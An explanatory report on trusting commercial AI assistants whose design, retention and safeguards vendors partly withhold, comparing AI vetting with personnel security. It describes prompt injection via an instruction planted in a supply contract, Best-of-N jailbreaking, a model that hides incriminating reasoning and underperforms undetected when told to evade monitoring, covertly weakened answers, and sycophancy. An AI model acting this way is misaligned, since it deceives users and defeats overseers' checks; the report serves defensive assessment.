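# Trusting Commercial AI Assistants Whose Design and Safeguards Are Undisclosed

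## What a commercial AI assistant is made of and what its vendor keeps undisclosed

A commercial AI assistant is a software product that takes requests in ordinary language and answers them or acts on them, for example by drafting text, searching, reading files or sending messages. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Each is built around a large language model, a program that generates text using billions of numerical parameters. The model's developer sets these parameters by training it on large quantities of text and other data. The assistant's vendor, the company that sells or runs it, may have developed the model itself or may license it from another company. The vendor adds much other software around the model, and a customer who gives the assistant a document relies on all of it.

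Vendors publish a lot about what their assistants can do and much less about how they built them. They disclose more about some parts of the product than others, and the gaps are easiest to see by following a single request through it.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an employee uploads a confidential supply contract and asks an assistant to summarise it and email the summary to a colleague.

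The employee enters the request in an app, which shows a text box, some settings and a list of connected accounts, such as a mailbox. The app rarely shows where the contract goes next. The contract usually leaves the device, because large models need more computing power than a phone or laptop has. Privacy International reports in *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* that Amazon now processes every request to its Alexa+ assistant on its own servers, and complains that companies are seldom clear about where data ends up after that.

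The vendor's software places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the employee's words before they reach the model. The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, calls for brief answers and for high-level summaries unless the person asks for depth, which could determine whether the email mentions an awkward indemnity clause. Anthropic is unusually open about these instructions. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that the company publishes current and past prompts for its Claude chat apps, though not for Claude Cowork or Claude Code. Even for the chat apps, the published text is incomplete. Willison found that the model could reproduce rules about ending abusive conversations that do not appear in it. When asked about the source, the model described extra blocks of instructions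 that the software adds when memory, web search, file creation and other features are on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but this one would explain where the unpublished rules came from.

Many products then choose between several models. A summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower one for harder reasoning, and a router that picks between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and the user's explicit wishes. The router also keeps learning from user behaviour. OpenAI's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a menu of Instant, Thinking and Pro models for subscribers, with a setting for automatic switching. The employee can see this menu, but not the rule that sent a forty-page contract to the fast model. Anthropic also switches models when its filters block a request. According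 to a company statement quoted by Constellation Research, when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Such labels help, although a vendor can change a model without changing its name.

Customers learn least about the model itself. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods of Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a long document on the tests, risks and safeguards of the company's then most capable public model, but only two short paragraphs cover how OpenAI made it. They mention "diverse datasets", filtering to reduce personal information, and training that rewards the model for reasoning before it answers. The test results take up far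 more room. However, OpenAI ran its tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) on the model without the safeguards that surround it in the product, so those scores don't measure how the complete assistant an employee uses would respond.

To send the email, the model outputs a structured command, and the vendor's software carries it out in the employee's mailbox. Other software may add notes stored from earlier chats, known as the assistant's memory, to the model's input. The employee typically sees a permission request and the sent message, but not the full text that the software assembled for the model. That text includes the contract, which the other party wrote. If that party planted an instruction in it, such as to copy the summary to an outside address, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood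 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% previously. This is encouraging for attacks like those OpenAI's automated attacker produces, but it is harder to say how well the result applies to a patient human adversary.

Filters screen the text on its way in and out. For Fable 5, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, or distillation, which means training another model on this one's outputs. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a different first screen for Claude Opus 5, a probe that reads the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a request). OpenAI monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which would include the emailing step. A customer notices a filter only when it visibly intervenes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box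 Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study a filter apart from the rest of the system.

The contract is now in the vendor's logs, and how long it stays there depends on the product, the settings and whether the vendor's filters flagged it. Anthropic tells consumers in *How long do you store my data?* that it erases deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days, but keeps flagged ones for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. According to an automated summary from Terms.Law (2026), Google can keep a chat from its consumer Gemini apps for up to three years if it picks the chat for human review, even after the user deletes it. Businesses often ask for zero data retention, under which the vendor stores no prompts or outputs. Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models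 in June 2026 and required 30 days of storage. Less than three months later it dropped the requirement for some enterprises, as CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*; OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring without storage a month earlier. Anthropic considers its new arrangement as protective of data as zero retention, according to Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Vendors publish their retention periods but usually don't disclose whether their filters flagged a particular contract.

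Vendors also let some staff and contractors read users' conversations. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers, some from outside service providers, read part of the data, and asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see. By that advice, the employee with the contract should not enter it. OpenAI allows a limited number of authorised staff to access consumer content and may send portions to contractors for labelling and safety work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to businesses that had to give up zero retention, describes the strictest limits. By default no employee can read these businesses' stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

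### Secrecy and inscrutability

The vendor knows much of what the employee cannot see but keeps it secret, including the tool instructions, the router's rule and the parameter count. Some behavior is also inscrutable. If the summary leaves out clause 14 and the employee asks why, the vendor may be unable to explain fully, even though it can inspect every parameter. This problem needs a different remedy from secrecy.

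Publishing a model's parameters would give outsiders roughly the access that the developer's own engineers already have. The Astra system card shows that OpenAI, despite complete access to the model, relies heavily on behavioural tests and on reading the chain of thought, the working notes that the model produces before its answer. OpenAI reports that reading the chain of thought has become less reliable. Astra controls these notes better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in them. When instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which would be unnecessary if the company could read the model's dispositions from its parameters.

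Inscrutability is a matter of degree, and published parameters are useful even when they don't fully explain a model. According to Casper and colleagues, they allow stronger attacks, further training that brings out dormant abilities, and tools that recover part of what happens inside the model. The probe in Claude Opus 5, for example, helps answer a narrow question about a request without anyone having to explain the whole model.

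Claude Fable 5 had a safeguard that Anthropic understood but users could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card described the safeguard, which applied to requests for help with frontier AI development. When the system detected such a request, it weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Gizmodo's *Anthropic apologizes for one of the guardrails on its Fable 5 model* quotes the card as explicitly contrasting this safeguard with those for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which users could see. Researchers and developers protested within hours. Anthropic apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the safeguard visible.

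That took only a notice, not a better understanding of the model. A user who now gets the notice learns nothing from it about why the model answers other questions as it does. The example is imperfect, since Anthropic also warned of false positives, and even a classifier's makers don't fully understand it when it misfires. The example also shows that a vendor can disclose something in a document without telling the person it affects.

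### Why vendors stay silent

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It said it would share further details with outside parties who could advise on weighing those considerations against the scientific value of openness. The report did include GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam, around the top 10% of test takers, as well as a system card and an explanation of how OpenAI had predicted some of the model's performance from much smaller models.

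Vendors have a serious competitive reason not to disclose how they train their models. Training a leading model is very expensive, and much of the money goes toward learning what works, including which data to use, in what proportions and order, and at what size. A rival who can read about those methods can skip the failed experiments. A vendor cannot take back what it publishes, and one that discloses alone gives up its advantage while its competitors keep their own methods secret. Trade secret law adds to the pressure because it protects a secret only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it.

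Security is vendors' best argument for not disclosing how their filters work. An attacker who knows what triggers a classifier can word prompts to avoid it, and even an open refusal is useful feedback. Anthropic describes a method called Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. After a visible block, the attacker knows to try the next variation. A covertly weakened answer is much less informative, which is probably the best argument for the covert limit in Fable 5. Security is also a reason to keep a model's parameters secret. Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more access because attacks that use a model's internals work better and faster, but a criminal with a stolen copy would have the same advantage. The theft could also harm people other than the vendor. According to OpenAI, Astra, if suitably equipped,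 can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage.

Liability is another reason for vendors to withhold details, although OpenAI did not list it among its reasons in 2023. If a vendor makes a precise promise about a safeguard and doesn't keep it, a claimant can quote the promise. A frank list of weaknesses is evidence that the vendor knew of them, and copyright holders may learn whom to sue from a list of training data. Readers can also infer a vendor's legal concerns from its system prompt if the prompt is published. Willison noticed that a long new section against reproducing song lyrics appeared in Anthropic's prompt within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company over its training data, and he doubted that this was a coincidence.

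When vendors withhold information for these reasons, ordinary customers have to take a good deal on trust. Whether the same reasons justify withholding it even from a vetted auditor bound by confidentiality is a separate question.

### What trust is placed in

Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted, and either often exists without the other. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) builds on this distinction from philosophy. Trust also depends on the task: the employee might reasonably trust the assistant to summarise the contract but not to send anything. The more evidence a person has, the less trust they need. The same paper distinguishes trust that is well founded on the available evidence from trust in a party that really is trustworthy. This second distinction matters to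 anyone judging a colleague's decision after a leak, because a careful decision can still turn out badly.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of trust. Trust in competence is the belief that a party can do what the user expects, and trust in alignment is the belief that it serves the user's interests and values. Users can place either kind of trust in the assistant or in the company that made it, so there are four separate questions to consider for the contract.

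| | Competence | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant | Does the summary contain the clauses that matter, and does the email reach the right colleague? | Does the assistant pursue what the employee asked for, and not some other goal picked up in training or from the file? |
| The company | Can it build filters that work and keep its logs secure? | Will it put the customer's confidentiality first when its own interests pull the other way? |

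Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a holiday-booking assistant that a user regards as a trusted friend, but that is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The assistant may be excellent at booking. The fault lies in the company's incentives, which the user would struggle to discover because only the company knows what the product optimises for. Where a vendor licenses its model from another company, the lower row of the table covers both companies, and a customer may have good reason to trust the model's developer but none to trust the firm that wrote the app.

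Some philosophers object that people can rely on machines but not trust them, because machines have no motives or commitments. Manzini and colleagues reply that people can trust a system indirectly, by trusting those who built and tested it, and that mere reliance requires predictability, which AI systems often lack. The objection still has some practical force, since if motives matter, the company's are the ones to examine.

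### Assurance and the three kinds of access

A hospital patient rarely knows the surgeon's motives, but has confidence in licences, professional norms and laws. Manzini and colleagues use an existing term, "assured reliance", for this confidence. They suggest that people should depend on such guarantees more than on trust when dealing with organisations whose interests may conflict with their own.

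For AI assistants, the corresponding term is assurance, which means justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, based on evidence that others can check. For example, Anthropic claims that staff open stored business conversations only through a controlled path, and the evidence would be the tamper-proof access log. An ordinary customer has the claim and a description of the log, which is not yet assurance. Some organisations are in a better position because they can add audit logs of access to their own data, which give them a record to examine.

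How much a reviewer can establish about an AI system depends on their access, and the standard terms for types of access come from Casper and colleagues. Black-box access means the reviewer can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access means they can inspect or alter the model's internals, such as its parameters and activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system other than the model itself, including training methods, data, code, internal test results, deployment details, and conversations with the staff who know them. Usage varies, however. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and training procedure as part of white-box access, so when a vendor announces a "white-box" review, it is worth asking exactly what the reviewers received.

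The same work argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access, since it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and is easy to repeat. Every customer has some, but the employee can only test the whole assistant at once, with its system prompt, router, filters and model working together. By running the contract through again, the employee can establish that the summary keeps omitting clause 14, but not which layer is responsible. Even full access to the model would not show whether someone at the vendor has read the contract, which only the access records and the people who keep them can establish.

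## How human assistants are vetted, and which parts of vetting work for AI

A company could give the same supply contract to a newly hired human assistant. Like the AI, the assistant would read confidential papers and send emails on the company's behalf, and nobody could inspect their intentions directly. Employers have long managed this problem by checking people before hiring them and supervising them afterwards. Security specialists call this personnel security, and it is meant to reduce insider risk, the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it.

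In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) examine how much of this practice applies to AI. Paul Martin used to head the British government's authority on protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and find that the definition also works for an AI system. They divide personnel security into pre-trust measures, the checks an employer makes before granting access, and in-trust measures, which continue as long as the person has access. Both depend on what they call foundations, such as governance and workplace culture.

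### What an employer checks

The employer first confirms the applicant's identity, usually from a passport or similar document, because later checks depend on searching under the right name. The employer then checks for a criminal record, confirms past jobs and qualifications with previous employers and universities, and asks referees what the applicant was like to work with. Confirming jobs and qualifications tests both the applicant's experience and the honesty of the CV. For sensitive posts, the checks may also cover links with criminals or hostile states, debts that could make the applicant easier to bribe, and psychological traits. Martin and Mercer report a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour among people with narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits.

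Many employers do much less than this. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. Of the victim organisations, 52% had checked the perpetrator's employment history before hiring, 50% criminal records, 33% education, 32% references and 20% credit. More than a third had made no checks.

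After hiring, a probation period lets the employer observe the assistant's work while dismissal is still easy. A manager supervises the assistant, and the company limits the assistant's access to the files and systems the job requires. Colleagues can report concerns in confidence, and auditors periodically compare the company's records with what happened. NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015), a guide from the authority Martin used to head, describes line managers as often the first to notice unusual behaviour.

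### How well the checks work

The evidence that these checks work is thin. Martin and Mercer write that personnel security relies heavily on customs and established practices, many of which have little empirical research behind them. In a debate hosted by CREST, a British centre for security research, Martin described a project at his laboratory that starts from the hypothesis that nobody knows how to measure insider risk or the effectiveness of personnel security. After a year and a half, he said, the hypothesis was holding up "quite well". Part of the difficulty is that the harms employers worry about are rare as well as serious, which leaves too few cases to analyse, as the consultancy BRG points out in *A Strategy for Validating Background Checks Could Save Employers from Legal Exposure*. Employers also cannot responsibly hire people with violent records just to find out what they do.

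In the ACFE data, 64% of victim organisations had run a background check on the perpetrator, and 88% of those checks had found nothing wrong. These figures do not show what share of fraudsters background checks miss, because the sample leaves out everyone whom an employer turned away after a check. It also leaves out honest employees. If 88% of them had clean checks too, the results would not help distinguish fraudsters from honest staff. If 99% of them did, a red flag would be twelve times as common among fraudsters, and employers would have good reason to heed it.

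One likely reason so many checks come back clean is that most fraud never leads to a criminal record. According to Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026), which discusses the same data, only 4% of cases involved someone with an earlier fraud conviction, and 85% of perpetrators had no known history of discipline for fraud. Victims referred just 54% of cases to law enforcement. Many who didn't thought internal discipline was enough or feared bad publicity. ACFE counts convictions in 72% of referrals, so fewer than two in five of these frauds would show up in the next employer's criminal record check.

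Roberts, Harms and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting the Counterproductive Employee in a Child-to-Adult Prospective Study*, avoided the selection problem by using a long-running study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, a group that no employer had picked. The study had court records up to age 18 and personality tests taken at 18. When participants were 26, a total of 930 described their own misconduct at work over the previous year, from lateness and arguments to theft. Early criminal convictions had almost no correlation with this misconduct (−0.01). Personality was a somewhat better predictor, with correlations of 0.24 for aggression and −0.23 for self-control. Job satisfaction at 26 had a similarly strong correlation (−0.20). A model combining background, personality and job conditions accounted for about 17% of the variation in misconduct between people.

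These results concern teenage convictions and mostly minor misconduct. Half the participants admitted to being late, but only 1% to stealing money. An adult conviction for embezzlement may well be more informative about an applicant for an accounting job. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that an old record predicts misconduct at work, and it suggests employers can influence behaviour through the conditions they offer.

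A check before hiring also comes too early for most insider cases, since it cannot detect a grievance that develops years later. Martin and Mercer say most known human insiders turned after joining. *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine, cites a 2013 government study in which only 6% of insider incidents were deliberate infiltrations. In the ACFE data, 10% of perpetrators had worked for their employer for less than a year, 45% for one to five years, and the rest for longer. New Zealand's security intelligence service reports in *New Zealand's Security Threat Environment* that a deliberate insider act often follows a period of pressure or out-of-character behaviour. Yet at the lower levels of British government vetting, Martin told CREST, policy requires a new check only every ten years.

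Most detection happens on the job. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE data, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to discover the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Surprise audits were associated with a 50% lower median loss. Organisations that take these measures may also be better run in other ways, so the measures probably explain only part of the difference. Colleagues also often stay silent. MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, a behavioural study of employees who did and did not report, put the reporting rate for insider threat incidents at no more than 39%.

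Martin nevertheless considers screening important, partly because it deters people with bad intentions from applying. That benefit would not appear in any sample of people who were hired.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 10,000 people apply for work as assistants and 50 of them would do serious harm. An employer's screening catches half of the harmful applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the screening is probably better than most employers could achieve.

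| | Would do harm | Would not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 25 | 498 | 523 |
| Passed | 25 | 9,452 | 9,477 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The screening flags about 523 people, and only 25 of them, or one in 21, would have done harm. Harmless people outnumber harmful ones by almost 200 to 1, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Among those who pass, the share who would do harm falls from 0.5% to about 0.26%.

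This nearly halves the risk, which could be well worth it in a job with access to state secrets. To achieve this, the employer must reject 498 harmless people or investigate them further. Anyone who turns harmful after joining adds to the 0.26%, so the employer still needs supervision, access limits and a way for colleagues to report concerns.

### The AI counterpart of each step

The table below extends Martin and Mercer's comparison to the full sequence of checks.

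| Human check | Nearest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Names of the vendor, model and version | The vendor can change the model or its instructions under the same name |
| Criminal record | Public reports of harmful incidents | Reports may be incomplete, and a new version has no past |
| Employment history and references | Other customers' experience | They may have used a different version, with other permissions |
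| Education | System card and benchmark scores | The vendor usually writes the card and chooses the scores |
| Finances and associations | The vendor's sources of income; the model's training data | Outsiders rarely learn what the data contained |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty and resistance to manipulation | Results depend on the instructions, and the model may recognise a test |
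| Probation | A trial on low-risk work | An update can replace the assistant that passed |
| Supervision | Human review and limited permissions | The assistant may produce more than anyone can read |
| Reporting channels | User reports; monitoring by other software | Another copy of the model may share the fault it should report |
| Audit | Activity logs and independent audits | The vendor holds much of the evidence |

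Checks on a person's past carry over least well to AI. Employers rely on courts, universities and former employers, which have no stake in whether the applicant gets the job. For an AI assistant, most of this information comes from the vendor. Martin and Mercer treat a model card, a document much like a system card, as a kind of CV. They suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems, which would give customers something closer to a criminal record check. Such records would have to specify the model version and the surrounding software to be useful, since the same model may behave well in one product and badly in another.

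A company choosing an AI assistant may also have only a handful that are good enough for the job, and if it rejects them all, it must do without. The employer in the example can reject 523 applicants and still have 9,477 left. Vetting also can't deter a model from applying, since a model doesn't decide whether to apply. Strict customers might still influence its vendor, which has a reason to fix a known weakness if it expects buyers to look for it.

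Some traits that employers want in a person are risky in an AI system. Martin and Mercer cite research that found nearly all the mainstream models of the time were sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also report that training a model to follow instructions can make it easier to manipulate. Employers value a human assistant who follows instructions closely, but an AI assistant that does so may also follow an instruction that the other party has hidden in the supply contract.

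In-trust measures carry over to AI much better. The company can give the assistant access to one folder instead of the whole archive, and can require a person to approve each email. It can also keep a fuller record than it could for a human, because software can log everything the assistant does in a mailbox but can't log a person photographing a contract with a phone. Martin and Mercer warn of "privilege creep", the gradual build-up of access as people change roles. An assistant accumulates access in the same way if an employee connects a mailbox for one task and never disconnects it.

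An AI assistant can also turn harmful after a company has begun to trust it. The vendor may update the model, well-meaning developers may gradually alter its instructions, or an outsider may plant instructions in a document. The company may get much less warning than it would with a person. In the ACFE data, 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag, such as living beyond their means. An assistant that obeys a planted instruction can be harmful for a single request and harmless again in the next. A manager's monthly review would be a poor way to catch this, but a rule that blocks emails to unknown addresses would work even if nobody had noticed the change.

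The foundations carry over to AI because they concern the organisation itself. Someone has to decide which tasks the assistant may do and who answers for the result. A written policy is a start, but it may not be enough. Rosalind Searle, an organisational psychologist who took part in the CREST debate, found that codes of conduct were positively associated with moral disengagement, the habit of reframing bad behaviour as acceptable. She thinks organisations with a code feel they have dealt with the problem, and she found informal ways of raising concerns more effective. Her research was about people, but a company could easily make the same mistake with AI if it issues a policy and never looks at how staff use the assistant.

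### A thousand copies of one assistant

Suppose one company hires 1,000 people who passed the screening, each with a 0.26% chance of being harmful. Another company runs 1,000 copies of a single AI model, which has a 0.26% chance of containing a harmful flaw. Both companies would have 2.6 harmful assistants on average.

If the people become harmful independently, the first company has a 93% chance of employing at least one harmful person, but only about one chance in 10,000 of employing more than ten. The second company has a 99.74% chance of having no harmful assistants and a 0.26% chance of having 1,000.

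The general formula gives the variance, a measure of how widely the number of harmful assistants is likely to vary around its average. For *n* assistants, each with probability *p* of being harmful, and a correlation *ρ* between any two of them, it is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

For independent people, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.6. For identical copies, *ρ* is 1 and the standard deviation is about 51. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 5.3, because 1,000 assistants form so many pairs.

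Real cases fall between these extremes. People influence one another and sometimes conspire. In the ACFE data, 49% of cases involved two or more perpetrators, and the median loss was $324,000 with three or more perpetrators, compared with $55,000 with one. Copies of a model work with different files, permissions and instructions, and most products add some randomness to the text they generate. A flaw that every copy shares may therefore cause harm in only a few of them, such as those that handle contracts with a particular kind of clause. The correlation between copies is still likely to be far higher than between strangers hired one at a time.

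In the first company, about 997 honest people work alongside the harmful ones and can report them. In the second, a manager might ask one copy to check another's summary, and both might omit clause 14 for the same reason. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors to check each other's outputs, which they compare to employees watching for misconduct by colleagues. This should help to the extent that the models have different flaws. A second vendor's model is a better check than a second copy, but it isn't fully independent, because developers train their models on overlapping text from the internet and use similar methods.

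Copies have advantages too. A test of one copy provides evidence about all of them, provided they run the same version with the same instructions, and the vendor can correct a fault in every copy at once. An employer that catches one dishonest person learns little about the other 999 and has to investigate them separately, but it can dismiss that person and carry on. A company that finds a serious flaw in its only model may have to suspend all 1,000 assistants at the same time, and its suppliers and competitors may be doing the same if they use that model. A company that depends on one model therefore needs another way to get the work done, even if the chance of failure is small.

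### Whom the assistant works for

Martin and Mercer judge trustworthiness by four qualities: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They find the last three reasonably easy to apply to AI systems, and benign intentions harder. Judging a commercial assistant's intentions means at least partly judging the vendor's, which shape the training and the system prompt.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks customers should be suspicious of the intentions of the companies behind AI assistants. His *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* argues that people use online services as if they were their agents, when the services are really "double agents, secretly working for their corporate owners". He points to Google, whose founders warned in 1998 that advertising gives a search engine mixed incentives. The company later sold advertisements and gradually blended them into its results.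 Schneier expects AI assistants to go the same way, with worse effects, because people will confide in them and treat them as friends. *Can You Trust AI?*, which he wrote with a data scientist, gives an earlier example, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which readily criticised other technology giants but claimed not to know whether Amazon was a monopoly.

The argument rests on incentives and the history of other products. It gives a customer a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't establish that a particular assistant is biased. Alexa's reply might have reflected a lawyer's caution more than a plan to mislead customers. Schneier also complains that the assistants' instructions are secret, which is less true of Anthropic's chat apps now that the company publishes most of their system prompts. Vendors also have an incentive to avoid bias, because a business that pays for an assistant can cancel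 its subscription if it discovers that the vendor has been steering its purchases, and other customers may follow.

Those incentives work only if someone can discover the steering, and this is the strongest part of Schneier's case. Human assistants can have divided loyalties too, which is why many employers require staff to declare outside interests and forbid them to accept gifts from suppliers. A buyer could ask a vendor for a similar declaration, covering paid placement, commissions and any instruction to favour the vendor's own products. If the declaration were part of the contract, a false answer would at least give the customer a claim. A commercial AI assistant is less like an employee than like a worker from an agency that also serves the company's competitors and can change the worker's instructions overnight. A company vetting such a worker would also look at the agency.

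### Where the comparison favours people, and where it favours AI

It would be unfair to reject an AI assistant only because it is inscrutable, since people are inscrutable too. Martin and Mercer note that a person's explanation of a decision can sound rational without reflecting what led to it, even if the person sincerely believes it. Many people seem to hold machines to a stricter standard. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people in over 30 countries which fictional AI products they would trust, and why. "Human favoritism" and the "black box" were two of the four main lines of reasoning in their answers.

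Employers can manage without reading an assistant's mind because the assistant has a lasting identity, a reputation and legal liability. An assistant who leaks a supply contract can lose a job and a career, and may face a lawsuit. These threats don't deter everyone. Mason Wilder, research director of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), told Security Management that many fraudsters treat dismissal as a minor setback and look for the same weakness at their next employer. But the threats do deter ordinary people every day, including those who have never had a background check.

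None of this transfers directly to a model. It has no career, and no court can fine it. Martin and Mercer say it is unsettled who should answer for an AI system's actions. In practice, a customer has to rely on the vendor having something to lose, so the contract is important. A clause that limits the vendor's liability to a few months of fees removes much of the pressure that would keep a person honest. Martin told CREST he was not convinced that a lack of accountability rules out decisions by machines. His doubt is reasonable for tasks where the machine is clearly more accurate and its errors are easy to reverse. Being able to hold someone liable matters more for the email with the contract attached, because nobody can recall it once it is sent.

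An employer can test an AI system in ways it could never test a person. A company can run the same contract through an AI assistant thousands of times with different planted instructions and count how often the assistant obeys them. It could not offer a job applicant a thousand different bribes and erase the applicant's memory after each one. With the vendor's permission, reviewers could also examine the model's internals during these tests. Martin and Mercer therefore consider language models well suited to testing. An ordinary customer, who has only black-box access, still has an advantage over someone vetting a human, but a smaller one than a reviewer with full access would have.

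### The lawyer's duty to supervise

The legal profession already has rules for relying on assistants whose work a lawyer cannot fully observe. Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires a lawyer who supervises a nonlawyer assistant to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional obligations. The lawyer is responsible for the assistant's breach if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing.

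The association applied its rules to generative AI in July 2024, in Formal Opinion 512. According to UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512*, the opinion builds on Rule 5.3 and the rules on competence and confidentiality, and also covers communication with clients, honesty towards courts, and fees. *ABA Says Lawyers Must Understand AI*, from the law firm Foley, explains that lawyers need a "reasonable understanding" of the technology, either their own or from experts, and must keep up as it changes. The Model Rules bind a lawyer only where a state has adopted them. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists California, Florida, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania among the states whose regulators have issued their own opinions or guidance on AI.

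This approach helps people in law and elsewhere judge a colleague's decision by whether the colleague took reasonable steps, not by whether the outcome was perfect. It also allows for a supervisor to act responsibly without knowing everything about an assistant. For example, a lawyer can check a model's summary against the contract without knowing the model's parameter count.

The standard is harder to meet when the missing information is about confidentiality, because a lawyer can't undo a disclosure the way they can correct a bad summary before it reaches the client. A lawyer who wants to use an assistant for the supply contract should therefore find out who can read the file and how long the vendor keeps it before uploading anything. The lawyer should then check the summary against the clauses that matter and personally approve the email. The duty of competence is continuing, so the lawyer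 has reason to ask those questions again after a significant update to the assistant.

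## Reading the vendor's documents and certificates

A lawyer who wants to know who can read an uploaded contract, and for how long, will usually find the answer in the vendor's own documents. Some contain promises that a customer can enforce or results that an outsider has checked. Others are closer to advertising, and both kinds often appear on the same web page. A buyer can separate them by copying each important claim into a table and recording what supports it.

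### Collecting the documents

The model's developer usually publishes the system card on its website, while the vendor provides the usage terms and retention policy. The buyer needs the versions for the plan the organisation will use, since consumer and business plans often have different rules on training and storage. Business terms commonly link to a list of subprocessors, the other companies that handle customers' data for the vendor. This list is worth reading early because it shows whether a supply contract will also involve a separate model developer, which may have its own retention rules.

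Many vendors also run a security portal, or "trust centre", that displays certification logos, but these show very little. The reports behind the certificates are often confidential, though vendors normally release them to serious customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The buyer should save a dated copy of everything, because a vendor can edit a web page at any time.

The claims table has six columns: the exact claim, the evidence for it, who tested it, the product and version it covers, the date of the test, and the exclusions. The buyer should copy each claim word for word, because people tend to broaden claims when they paraphrase them. "We do not train on business data by default" easily becomes "they don't train on our data", which drops "business" and "by default". The date should be that of the test, not of the page that mentions it. Where information is missing from the documents,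 the buyer should write "not stated" rather than "no", because the vendor may have run a test without publishing anything about it.

### What developers disclose about their models

Anyone who fills in such a table will often write "not stated". *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which assistants and other products are built. It awards a score out of 100 using 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Several are directly relevant to a buyer's decision, including whether the company discloses a retention policy, a log of changes to the model, and the default system prompt.

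The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent, whose findings they checked by hand. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

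Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and the models' economic effects. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure, and someone reading a system card for evidence of competence has no way to tell whether this happened.

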